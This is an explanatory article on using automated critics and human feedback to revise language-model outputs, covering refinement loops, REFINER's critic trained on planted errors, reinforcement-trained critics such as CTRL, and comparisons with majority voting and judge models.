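# Automated critics and human feedback in the revision of AI outputs

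## How a critic is used to revise a model's output

A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to requests, often makes mistakes in its first reply to a hard request. A second pass can repair some of them. One common method is to show the model a critique of its reply and ask for a new version. A person can write the critique, but people review slowly. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that each of the collections of expert-marked model outputs they used took substantial effort to build and still covers only a few thousand outputs. A system in everyday use produces that many within seconds. Developers have therefore begun to use models as reviewers too, which raises the question of whether an automated critic can replace a person, and whether it can do so without human-written feedback in its training.

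### The refinement loop

A critic is a model that reads a draft answer and describes in words what is wrong with it. The generator, the model that wrote the draft, then uses this critique to revise it. For example, a problem might ask how many pencils a school has left if it buys 9 boxes of 12 and hands out 15. The generator drafts 9 + 12 = 21, and 21 − 15 = 6. The critique might read, "The operator in the first step is incorrect. The number of boxes should be multiplied by the number of pencils in each box." The generator then receives the problem, its draft and the critique, and produces the correct answer, 9 × 12 = 108, and 108 − 15 = 93.

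With x for the task, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draft: the generator produces y₀ from x.
2. Critique: the critic produces c from x and y₀.
3. Revision: the generator produces y₁ from x, y₀ and c.

The generator receives the critique as extra input at inference time, when somebody uses the trained model. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change, so it may well make the same mistake again tomorrow. A critique at inference time improves a single answer, whereas training a model on critiques changes all its later answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, organises the field around this distinction.

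The revision, y₁, can go back to the critic, and the model then produces y₂ from y₁ and a new critique, often with the earlier drafts and critiques kept in view. This is the refinement loop, and it needs a stopping rule. Some systems stop after a fixed number of rounds, others when the critic reports no further error. The choice of rule can affect whether any revision happens. Reflexion, a method from 2023, prompts the model after each attempt to judge whether its own answer is correct, and starts another round only if the reply is no. When Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the reply was "correct" for all 300 mathematics questions, so the model never revised an answer, and nothing in the output showed that the loop hadn't run.

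### Who or what supplies the critique

In Self-Refine, also from 2023, one model writes a draft, criticizes it, and rewrites it in light of the criticism, with a separate prompt for each step. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no extra training and no second model. Its obvious weakness is that the same model that added 9 and 12 now has to identify adding as the mistake. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse where the generator and critic share blind spots, meaning errors that the generator makes and the critic also misses.

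A separately trained critic is a second model trained to find faults. It can be much smaller than the generator, and its training can focus on the kinds of error that matter for one task. A person can also act as the critic without any change to the other steps. Critiques from any of these sources vary in how specific they are. A critique of the pencil draft could be "that's wrong", "the first step is wrong" or "multiply in the first step", and the more specific it is, the less the generator has to work out.

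Tools can supply feedback too. A test suite runs a piece of code and reports which checks failed, and a proof checker does something similar for a mathematical proof. Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that tries to fix a reported fault in a software project. It writes a patch, runs the project's tests and uses the error messages to revise the patch. Strictly speaking, such a tool resembles a verifier, a model that scores an output as right or wrong, with or without an explanation. The error message shows where the program broke, but the generator still has to work out why. The tool's feedback is accurate about what it checks, but it is available only for tasks where somebody has built a check.

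### Three meanings of "without human data"

Claims that a critic works "without human data" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that a machine produces the critiques at inference time, with no person involved. A stronger claim is that the critic was trained without human-in-the-loop data, meaning critiques, ratings or corrections that people made by looking at model outputs. Many automated critics do not meet this standard. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the critic models Shepherd and CriticGPT among those that rely heavily on critiques from human annotators. The strongest claim is that the developers used no human-made gold answers (reference solutions they take as correct) at any stage.

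The pencil problem shows how the two weaker claims can hold for a critic while the strongest fails. Suppose a dataset of school problems already contains the correct equation, 9 × 12 − 15. A short program replaces the multiplication sign with a plus sign. Because the program introduced the error, it can also describe it by filling in a template: "the operator in the first step is incorrect." Thousands of these pairs of equation and critique will train a critic, and nobody has to read a model's output or write a critique. Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, trained a critic in roughly this way, "without expensive human-in-the-loop data." The method still depends on the dataset for the correct equations.

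Gold answers can also be used at a later stage. The most effective critic in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) learns from critiques that a model wrote after first analysing a reference solution. This method also needs no human critiques, but it does need reference solutions, which are plentiful for school mathematics. For a medical letter or a piece of policy advice there may be none, and writing them could take as much expert time as writing critiques.

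### What standing in for a person would require

An automated critic can replace a person on a given kind of task if, at a stated cost, its critiques lead to final outputs as good as those from the person's critiques. Both must critique the same drafts, and the same generator must do the revising. Revising with the automated critic should also produce better outputs than spending the same amount on additional drafts. Otherwise, the critic may not be worth running even if it matches the person.

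Critics need to be compared on the same drafts and with the same generator because generators differ greatly in how they use feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program as the critic. The tasks were to write text of an exact length, with certain words in certain positions, or under several such rules at once. After every draft, the program reported all remaining violations, so the feedback was always complete and correct. Each of the 19 models could revise its text up to eight times. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the weakest model's final text met every requirement in 17.4% of cases, and the strongest model's did in 99.8%.

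Better first drafts could account for some of that gap, so Jiang and colleagues also had models revise one another's work on the exact-length tasks. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases, and Qwen3 14B itself in 15.8%. Another model in the study, when told exactly how many words to add or cut, typically left the word count unchanged for every request between cutting ten words and adding twenty. The models differ in uptake, meaning whether they make the changes requested in a critique. A trial that gave human critiques to one generator and automated critiques to another would largely measure the difference in uptake and reveal little about the critics.

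Revision also requires a way to judge the final output. Kumar and colleagues use a program to check the revision whenever a critique has gone back to the generator. A model in that role could share the critic's mistakes and rate a revision as better because it followed a bad critique. Their experiments also include a control in which the generator is told only to revise. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the first drafts met 84% of the constraints. The bare request to revise raised this to 87%, and an error-free list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. An oracle critic, an idealised critic that sees the gold answer and never errs, would provide such a list. A second attempt without feedback therefore achieved half of the six-point gain seen with perfect feedback.

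### The comparison with extra drafts

A refinement loop makes the model write more, and writing more tends to raise accuracy whatever the text contains. Mirzaei counts seven model calls for Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism, compared with one for a plain answer. The same seven calls could instead produce seven independent attempts at the pencil problem. If five attempts give 93 and two give 6, the majority answer is 93. This method, called self-consistency or majority voting, needs no critic.

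To make the comparison fair, Mirzaei counted every token (a fragment of text, often a word or part of one) that each method generated, including critiques, and asked how accurate majority voting would be with the same number. On 150 competition problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 66.7% with Self-Refine, using about 2,600 tokens per question, while voting with the same number of tokens reached 73.0%. A single attempt also reached 66.7%, using about 540 tokens, so three rounds of criticism did not improve accuracy. Self-Refine trailed voting in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.6 to 6.3 points, and three of those gaps remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. A gain over the first draft is therefore weak evidence for self-criticism, since voting with the same number of tokens may gain more. The models were small and each criticised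 its own work, so the result does not settle how a frontier model or a separately trained critic would perform.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, but it compares equal numbers of drafts that took very different amounts of computing. The study drew eight drafts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, put each through four rounds of self-criticism and rewriting, and then took a vote. On 500 competition problems, this scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised drafts. Each refined draft took thirteen calls to the model, one for the first attempt and three in each round, while an unrevised draft took one. The study reports the amount of computing separately, and it also tests the effect of the critiques more directly. With the critique step removed and the rewriting kept, the same model scored 55.6%, so the critiques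 themselves added 2.4 points.

Voting works only where answers are short enough to count. Eight versions of a letter to a patient will all be different, so a verifier or a reader has to choose among them, and the total cost should include that step. If a person writes the critiques, the total should also include their time. Their paid minutes replace tokens, so a fair comparison has to put a price on both.

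### Why agreement with human ratings is a weaker test

Many benchmarks check whether a critic's verdicts match those of people, which is much easier than testing whether its critiques improve revisions. But a verdict can be right while the critique is useless. For example, "Wrong, because 21 − 15 is 5" correctly rejects the pencil draft, but 21 − 15 is 6, so a generator that followed the critique would replace one wrong answer with another.

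Critiques often reach the right verdict on a draft but are still of low quality. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that counts a critique as good if its verdict on the draft matches the known label. The verdict matched in 81.3% of all critiques, but nearly a third of these (26.0% of the total) were of low quality. Another 14.6% of the total were of high quality, but their verdicts did not match. Tang and colleagues propose scoring a critique by whether the corrected answer is right, which is much closer to what a user wants from it. They acknowledge that a model can ignore the draft and solve the problem afresh, so they adjusted the prompt and added a check to limit this.

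Ratings of the revised answers are also unreliable when they come from a judge model, a model that decides which of two outputs is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into sound answers and had a model repair each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. In 205 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the error. A stronger judge model, which could also declare a tie, picked the fixed version in 54.6% of those cases. An evaluation that relied on this judge would have missed much of the improvement from feedback, and so would a critic that agreed closely with the judge.

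### Replace people, keep them, or combine the two

Some argue for replacing people with automated critics because human critiques are scarce and a critic can learn from artificial errors, the results of running code or machine-assigned labels. Others argue for keeping people because human feedback contains information the models lack. As evidence, Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that feedback from real conversations raised the share of problems a large model resolved from 70% to 89%. A third group would combine the two by having the critic search for possible errors and a person discard the false alarms.

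## The case for replacing people: a critic trained on artificial errors

Paul and colleagues made the most direct case for replacing people in April 2023, when they released REFINER, a method that pairs a generator with a small, separately trained critic. They claim that training the critic requires no human-in-the-loop data and that a person can take its place at inference time. Systems that learned from written feedback mostly relied on people to write it, and earlier attempts to automate critics for reasoning tasks had had little success. REFINER's models are small or obsolete by 2026 standards, and today's leading models can easily solve its arithmetic problems, but the idea of training a critic on errors planted in correct answers has lasted longer.

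### Making the errors

The critic in REFINER comments on the intermediate steps of an answer. The generator writes these steps first, then derives the answer from the task and the steps. Paul and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In math word problems, the intermediate step is an equation and the answer is its value. In a synthetic logic exercise, the generator receives five artificial rules and a fact, writes down the inferences that follow, and states a conclusion. In the third task, the generator receives a short story with a situation, an intention and an immoral action. It writes the moral norm that the action violates, then a moral action that would serve the same intention.

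For each task, they picked a few kinds of error by hand and wrote a template sentence for each kind:

| Task | Kind of error | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | Wrong number | The [position] number in [equation] is incorrect. |
| | Wrong operator | The operator in [equation] is incorrect. |
| | Missing operator | An operator is missing. |
| Synthetic logic | Invalid inference | The [name] operator makes inference rule [number] invalid. |
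| | Missing link | Missing link between the fact and the rules. |
| | Missing implicit knowledge | The implicit knowledge is missing. |
| Moral stories | Norm reversed | Contradiction |
| | Norm that does not fit the story | Semantically misaligned: "[text snippet]" |

Suppose a bakery makes 40 rolls, sells 12 and packs the rest in bags of 4. The math data replace numbers with names, so 40 becomes number0, 12 becomes number1 and 4 becomes number2. The correct steps are `#0: number0 − number1` and `#1: #0 ÷ number2`, which give 28 rolls and 7 bags. A rule-based program corrupts these steps by omitting, replacing or adding something. It might change the first step to `#0: number0 − number2`. The feedback for that error would then be "The second number in #0 is incorrect." The problem, the corrupted steps and this feedback make up one training example.

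The other way to make errors is to prompt GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with the problem, the correct steps, the kind of error wanted and a few examples. The model then writes incorrect steps of that kind. Paul and colleagues generated 30,000 corrupted items for math, 30,000 for moral stories and 20,000 for logic. They mention the expense of GPT-3.5 as a limitation.

Changing an equation almost always makes it wrong, but a changed moral norm may still be plausible. In one story from the training data, Paula goes shopping and leaves her dog at home with an empty water bowl. The correct norm is "You must always be kind to animals." The program combined a random judgement with a phrase from the story to produce "It's rude to leave the dog at home", which is labelled implausible even though some dog owners would agree with it. Artificial corruption therefore gives more reliable labels for tasks with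 one right answer than for other tasks.

The critic itself is a version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, with 220 million parameters. It sees the problem together with either the correct steps or a corrupted version, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(β) = −log p_β(f(u) | x, u),

where β stands for the critic's parameters, u for the steps it sees (correct or corrupted) and f(u) for the right feedback on them. The loss is low when the critic assigns a high probability to the right template sentence. For correct steps, the right feedback is that there is nothing to fix, so the critic also has examples from which to learn when to leave a draft alone.

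### Training the generator to use feedback

The generator trains separately. It starts with a warm-up on 10% of the training data, in which it learns to write correct steps without any feedback, because otherwise its first drafts would be close to random. After that it samples several drafts for each problem. The system picks one at random and attaches feedback to it, and the generator learns to write the correct steps from the problem, the draft and the feedback. Over T rounds, the loss is

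L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(z | x, z′ₜ, fₜ),

where θ stands for the generator's parameters, z for the correct steps, z′ₜ for the draft in round t and fₜ for the feedback on it. T was 3 in training. Sampling several drafts exposes the generator to a wider range of mistakes and therefore of feedback.

During this stage the feedback comes from an oracle critic, which compares the draft with the gold equation. The trained critic is used only at inference. If the generator then drafts `#0: number0 − number2` for the bakery problem, it subtracts 9 bags from 36 rolls. The critic outputs "The second number in #0 is incorrect", and the generator has to find the correct number. If it writes `#0: number0 − number1`, the critic should output "No hint", and the loop stops.

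### Equation accuracy with and without the critic

The main test used 1,000 problems from SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems harder than those the models had trained on. An equation counted as correct only if it matched the gold equation exactly. Paul and colleagues report averages over three runs for a generator of 220 million parameters:

| Set-up | Correct equations (%) |
|---|---|
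| Generator trained without feedback | 34.1 |
| Generator trained with feedback, no critic at inference time | 39.8 |
| The same, with a critic trained on errors made by GPT-3.5 | 44.1 |
| The same, with a critic trained on errors made by rules | 47.2 |
| The same, with an oracle critic | 66.0 |

The full method gains 13.1 points over the baseline, but the trained critic accounts for only 7.4 of them. The generator scores 39.8 without any critic at inference time, so the other 5.7 points come from training it with feedback from the oracle. The 7.4 figure may overstate the critic's contribution, because removing the critic also removes the second attempt, which helped even without feedback in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

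The critic trained on GPT-3.5's errors was weaker than the one trained on errors from the simple rules, but it still added 4.3 points. That result matters for tasks where nobody can write a corruption rule as simple as swapping an operator, because a large model can at least attempt a plausible wrong answer to almost anything.

The critic also took little compute to run. A 220-million-parameter generator with a critic of the same size scored 47.2, about the same as a 770-million-parameter model without a critic, which scored 46.7. Adding the small critic and the feedback training to the larger model raised its score by 7.1 points to 53.8, compared with a gain of 13.1 points for the smaller model. Paul and colleagues also trained the small generator by reinforcement learning, using a numerical score for how closely its output overlapped with the gold text. Its accuracy fell to 31.5, which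 suggests that a single number gave the model too little information. They caution that a score based on human values might do better.

### The same critic with GPT-3.5

To test whether the critic could help a model other than the one trained alongside it, Paul and colleagues gave its feedback to GPT-3.5, which had about 800 times as many parameters and received no extra training, only a prompt with two worked examples. GPT-3.5's answer accuracy on SVAMP rose from 67.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.6% under Self-Refine, where it criticised its own work. The trained critic also beat Self-Refine by 1.2 to 3.2 points with ChatGPT as the generator and on GSM8K, a second set of school problems.

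Majority voting was a stronger baseline. With GPT-3.5 on SVAMP it scored 69.5%, 1.1 points below the critic, and with ChatGPT on GSM8K it scored 76.1% to the critic's 75.9%. Margins this small could depend on how many attempts went into each vote. Combining voting with the critic worked better than either alone, reaching 72.1% and 78.1% on the same two tests. The critic was apparently correcting some mistakes that more attempts did not remove.

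A direct test of the feedback, on 500 instances per task, shows one reason for the small critic's lead over self-criticism. On math problems, its feedback matched the correct template sentence in 69.5% of cases, and GPT-3.5's did in 63.5%. The gap was much wider on the logic task, at 95.5% against 34.5%, while the two were nearly equal on moral norms. GPT-3.5 recognised correct steps well but often failed to name the error in incorrect ones. However, it had seen only two examples of each kind of error, and scores on an exact-match test depend on familiarity with the template as well as insight into the mistake. The logic task, with its artificial rules and fixed phrasing, also favours a specialist more than most real work would.

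Better reasoning steps did not always lead to better answers. On the logic task, the critic raised GPT-3.5's share of correct inferences from 14.3% to 21.1%, but its share of correct conclusions rose only from 40.6% to 42.1%. Paul and colleagues suggest that the model either does not use the steps it writes or fails to reason from them. This limits how much a critic that comments only on steps can achieve, even when its feedback is accurate.

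### Human ratings of the moral stories

Moral norms have no single correct wording, so Paul and colleagues had people rate the outputs for 100 stories. Three raters judged whether each norm and action was relevant to the story, and the majority decided. The baseline was the 770-million-parameter generator without a critic.

Raters found 69% of REFINER's norms relevant, compared with 49% of the baseline's. For actions, the figures were 73% and 58%. In one story, Jack has the flu and goes to a party anyway. The baseline's norm was "It's bad to be sick". REFINER's norm, that it is bad to spread germs, is much closer to what Jack did wrong.

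This is REFINER's largest improvement over a strong baseline, and it comes on the task least like arithmetic. It is also the hardest to interpret. Agreement among the raters on REFINER's norms was low, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Paul and colleagues recruited the raters through an online marketplace and paid them ten cents for a task of about five minutes. The ratings also cover the whole method, so they do not separate the critic's contribution at inference time from the effect of training with feedback. The critic's hints for this task contain phrases from the dataset's norms, which lean heavily towards Western customs, as Paul and colleagues acknowledge. A critic trained on these hints will tend to steer drafts towards those customs.

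### How much wrong feedback the generator can take

To see how accurate a critic needs to be, Paul and colleagues added noise to the oracle's feedback on math problems. At noise level ε, each piece of feedback had a probability ε of being replaced by random feedback.

In one version of the experiment, the generator trained with a perfect oracle and received noisy feedback only at inference time. With 25% noise, it already did worse than with REFINER's trained critic. Above 50%, the feedback significantly harmed its performance. Paul and colleagues suggest that a generator trained on perfect feedback learns to rely on it, so it also acts on feedback that is wrong.

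The other version added the noise to the feedback during training. Noise levels below 50% made no statistically significant difference to the results. Above 75%, the generator learned to ignore feedback altogether, so it no longer mattered whether a trained critic or the oracle supplied it. A moderate amount of bad feedback in training therefore seems harmless, which helps when no oracle is available. The experiment does not show whether training on such feedback also makes the generator more resistant to bad feedback later.

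REFINER's critic failed to match the right sentence in about 30% of math cases, yet it did better than an oracle whose feedback was random 25% of the time. The two numbers come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the kind of error matters as well as the rate. A trained critic may point to the right step but name the wrong fault, or it may overlook a mistake and leave the draft unchanged. Random feedback can lead the generator to change a number that was already correct.

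### Whether a person could take the critic's place

Paul and colleagues' second claim is that a person can replace the critic at inference time, but they report no experiment, in the main text or the appendices, in which people wrote the feedback. People took part only by rating the moral stories. The instructions they published with their code also cover only a trained critic.

The oracle is the closest thing to a human critic in the results. Its lead over the trained critic, 66.0 to 47.2, is a poor estimate of how much better a careful person would do, partly because the oracle had three rounds of feedback and the trained critic had one. The extra rounds could matter a great deal with feedback this terse. If the generator is told only that an operator is wrong, it has just three others to try, and with several attempts and a perfectly reliable "No hint" at the end, it can find the right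 one largely by elimination. The results do not include an oracle limited to one round or a trained critic given three, so nobody can tell how much of the 18.8-point gap comes from better feedback.

A person's feedback could also be better or worse than the oracle's. People misread problems and overlook mistakes, whereas the oracle has access to the gold equation. But a person can write "subtract the 12 rolls that were sold", which practically gives away the answer, while the oracle can only indicate that the second number is incorrect. Human critiques might therefore score above 66.0 or below 47.2. REFINER's own generator could also handle them poorly, since it was trained with only a few fixed feedback sentences for each task. GPT-3.5 would probably handle free-form advice better.

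The first claim is better supported, since nobody critiqued, rated or corrected model outputs to train the critic. But REFINER needs gold answers for more than making the corrupted steps. During training, the oracle compares drafts with the gold answers, and the generator learns by reproducing them. People also had to decide which errors the critic should catch, which for arithmetic equations were wrong numbers, wrong operators and missing operators. Listing errors is quick for school arithmetic but would take far longer for legal advice, where errors are harder to list and a template sentence would rarely be enough to explain them. Paul and colleagues name the task-specific critic and its limited set of errors as the main limitations of the work.

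In their manual check of 100 math cases, the critic was sometimes right but the generator still wrote a wrong equation, either because it failed to follow the feedback or because the feedback was ambiguous. In other cases the feedback was incomplete or only partly correct. The critic also failed on equations with several mistakes. Its templates mostly name one fault at a time, so even a perfect critic of this type might need a second round to address a second fault.

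### Artificial errors and real ones

The deeper worry about the method is that real errors may differ from planted ones. REFINER offers some reassurance, since its critic trained on planted errors and then improved drafts containing the generator's own errors. Later evidence from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, is less encouraging. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct themselves partway through four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step.

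The researchers took more care than most to make the errors realistic. For multiplication, they studied the errors that trained models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote a program to imitate them. To check the imitation, they collected 100 real errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each one. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors appeared, digit for digit, among the artificial ones.

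The models nevertheless learned mainly to spot the planted errors. In the test, they had to continue a calculation that broke off right after a mistake. On Sudoku, one model flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of real ones. On multiplication, another flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of real ones. A model specialised in mathematics did best, recognising 78% of real multiplication errors, but it corrected only 40% of the real errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Overall accuracy rose little or not at all on multiplication, and by about ten points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

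Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. Planted errors fall at random points in a calculation, whereas a model's own errors occur where the model is prone to go wrong on that particular problem. A critic trained on a nearly complete list of error types can therefore still be unprepared for them. The models in this study were checking their own work, and a separate critic might be less prone to go wrong at the same points. REFINER's 7.4 points are some evidence of this. Even so, Wu and colleagues' result weakens any argument that a critic will work because its training covered the right kinds of error.

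One response is to also train the model that plants the errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a math solution to introduce an error that is hard to notice. The other, the critic, tries to catch it. The winner of each round receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1, so each model has to improve as the other does.

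To check that a planted error really is an error, Chen and colleagues have a third model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This filter removes harmless changes, such as the doubtful norm about Paula's dog, but it works only where somebody can check the final answer.

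Over two rounds of the game, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions to math problems in which people marked the errors. These human labels are independent of the game, so the skill carries over to errors that the sneaky generator did not write. As on CriticBench, however, the score measures only the critic's verdicts.

Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to do without manual labels, which they argue are expensive and go out of date as new models make new kinds of mistakes. The method reduces the need for these labels but doesn't remove it. The sneaky generator and the critic are both first trained on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps in model solutions. Those judgements were also used to select the roughly 21,800 critiques from which the critic first learned. GPT-4 chose among five predefined types of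 error when preparing the sneaky generator's first examples. Unlike REFINER's critic, this critic therefore used human-in-the-loop data.

Researchers also use planted errors to test models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-5 receives a question with its correct answer and writes natural-sounding reasoning that stops immediately after an arithmetic mistake, with no hint that anything is wrong. A reasoning model then has to recover from the mistake. If Wu and colleagues' findings carry over to larger models, a test like this could overstate how often a model recovers from its own mistakes.

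The alternative is to show the critic real drafts along with the gold answer, so that it can find the errors. People can still plant errors by hand, as they did for CriticGPT, and other developers reward critics when their feedback leads to successful revisions. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) instead uses a critic similar to REFINER's oracle. The critic reads a student model's attempt at a problem and then a correct solution, and lists up to five errors, each with a short quotation from the attempt. Its task is harder than that of REFINER's oracle, which only had to compare two short equations. This critic must find where a long piece of reasoning first went wrong, and the correct solution may have taken a different route. The instructions reflect this difficulty. They tell the critic to list every plausible location if it is unsure, but a few lines later they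 tell it to report only errors it is certain of.

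## The case for replacing people: critics trained on outcomes and automatic labels

Another way to train a critic without human critiques is to have it comment on the generator's real drafts and reward it when the revision turns out well. Reinforcement learning then makes critiques like the rewarded ones more likely. Unlike planting errors, this method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what an error looks like. A critique with the right verdict but the wrong reason usually gets no reward, because it rarely leads to a better revision. Judging whether a revision has turned out well is easy for a program that comes with tests, but much harder for a proof or a short story.

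### Rewarding the revision

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a critic of 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger, revise its outputs, without changing GPT-3 itself. On two tasks, summarising passages and planning everyday activities, the critic's reward was the word overlap between GPT-3's revision and a reference text. On the third, alphabetising words, the reward was based on how close the revised list was to the correct one.

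On the alphabet task, training on a reward improved a critic first trained on planted errors. As in REFINER, a program corrupted correct answers and wrote the matching critiques, such as "The word mug is missing." GPT-3's first drafts were correct for 63.7% of lists. With a critic trained only on the planted errors, accuracy fell to 38.9%, probably because GPT-3 made other kinds of mistakes. Training the critic further on the reward raised accuracy to 66.1%, but the instruction "Improve the answer" alone reached 65.9%, so the finished critic was hardly better than no critic.

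Human critiques still led to better revisions, especially in planning. Planning revisions scored 21.3 for overlap with the reference when the critic wrote the feedback and 39.1 when a person did. For summaries, the scores were 52.6 and 55.8. The critics for these two tasks had also been trained to imitate human critiques, about 14,000 of them for summaries, before they were trained with rewards.

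CTRL, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, needs no human critiques because it works on code. Let x be a programming problem, y′ the generator's draft, c the critique and y the revised program. Training adjusts the critic's parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[R(y)], where c ~ Q_θ(c | x, y′) and y ~ π(y | x, y′, c).

Here Q_θ is the critic, π is the fixed generator, and R(y) is 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. In words, the critic should write whatever makes a passing revision most likely.

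A single pass or failure is a noisy signal, since the generator might have succeeded with a poor critique. The critic therefore writes several critiques of the same draft, the generator revises once with each, and training compares the results:

Aᵢ = (R(yᵢ) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four critiques leads to a passing program, its value of A is about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so the successful critique becomes more likely and the rest less so. If all four revisions pass, or all four fail, the group teaches the critic nothing. Training thus concentrates on drafts where the wording of the critique matters.

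The critic and the generator both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters. Before the reward stage, the critic saw test results, wrote critiques based on them, and then learned to write the same critiques without the results. The following scores are for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems:

| Feedback on the draft | Final programs that pass (%) | Repaired (%) | Broken (%) |
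|---|---|---|---|
| None, first draft only | 7.88 | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critique by GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Critic after imitation stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL critic, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |
| Self-critique with test results in view | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

In one round, the CTRL critic repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o, but it did better overall because it led the generator to break fewer working programs. It also matched an untrained model that had the test results while writing its critique, although the CTRL critic has no access to tests after training.

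The CTRL critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, whose pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 25.45% after five rounds. But on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the trained critic (34.11%) than with the same critic before training (35.54%). When Qwen2.5-Coder did the revising on that benchmark, the share of programs that ran out of time rose from 10.54% to 16.61%.

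Nobody had to read a draft or write a critique for any of this, but the 18,820 training problems came from programming contests and already had tests. CTRL also keeps the generator fixed throughout training, whereas developers keep improving theirs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic and generator together, as small sets of added parameters on one shared model, so that the critic learns from the mistakes the generator makes at each stage.

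### Tasks without a test

Most writing has no test suite. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, put a judge model in its place. The generator writes M = 5 revisions for each critique, and the judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the draft y₀. The reward is what they call critique utility:

CU(c) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ PS(yⱼ, y₀),

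where PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. A critique that leads to four better revisions and one tie earns 0.9. The judge makes every comparison twice with the order swapped, since judge models can favour whichever text comes first.

Yu and colleagues call the method Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization and trained critics with it on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. Training raised the utility of an 8-billion-parameter critic's critiques, now judged by GPT-4, from 75.8% to 84.3%, above the 82.2% scored by an untrained critic of 70 billion parameters. But a judge's preferences are an imperfect substitute for checking the answer. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, generators solved 42% of problems in their first drafts, 71% after feedback from the small trained critic and 76% after feedback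 from the large untrained one.

They also had people compare the trained critic's critiques of 200 drafts, and the resulting revisions, with those from three other models: the same model before training, the 70-billion-parameter model, and a critic trained to write critiques that a judge model prefers. People's net preference for the trained critic's critiques ranged from 8.5 percentage points over the critic trained on preferences to 50.5 points over the large model. Their net preference for its revisions was close to 20 points in all three cases. How much people like a critique therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it helps, which counts against paying them to rate critiques as training data.

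A reward based only on the revision can also credit the wrong critique, because a second attempt may be better regardless of the feedback, and generators differ in how much they act on feedback. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) therefore show a judge model the whole exchange: the request, the draft, the critique and the revision. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether that weakness improves, and whether everything still fits the request. Its score, from 1 to 10, is the critic's reward.

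The controls help separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second attempt. First drafts by an 8-billion-parameter generator scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Second drafts scored 73.30 without a critique, 72.88 with a critique written for a different text, and 75.11 with the trained critic's critique of the draft itself. With critiques from an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, they scored 73.82.

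Kim and colleagues then trained the generator on pairs in which the revision was better than the draft, went back to training the critic, and alternated in this way for three rounds. The score for first drafts rose to 76.72, compared with 75.96 when critic and generator each had a single, longer stage of training. Part of the benefit comes from training the critic for the specific generator it is used with. The critic trained for one generator raised that generator's score by 3.63 points, while critics trained for two smaller generators raised it by 2.29 and 2.75. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, three students preferred the three-round version's output in 36 cases and the single-stage version's in 5.

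One judge model, gpt-oss-120B, set the reward without human involvement. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the exchanges, it chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts. This agreement rules out a quirk of one judge, but two models may agree on something that a careful reader would reject. The student comparison is reassuring on this point, though 50 prompts is a small sample.

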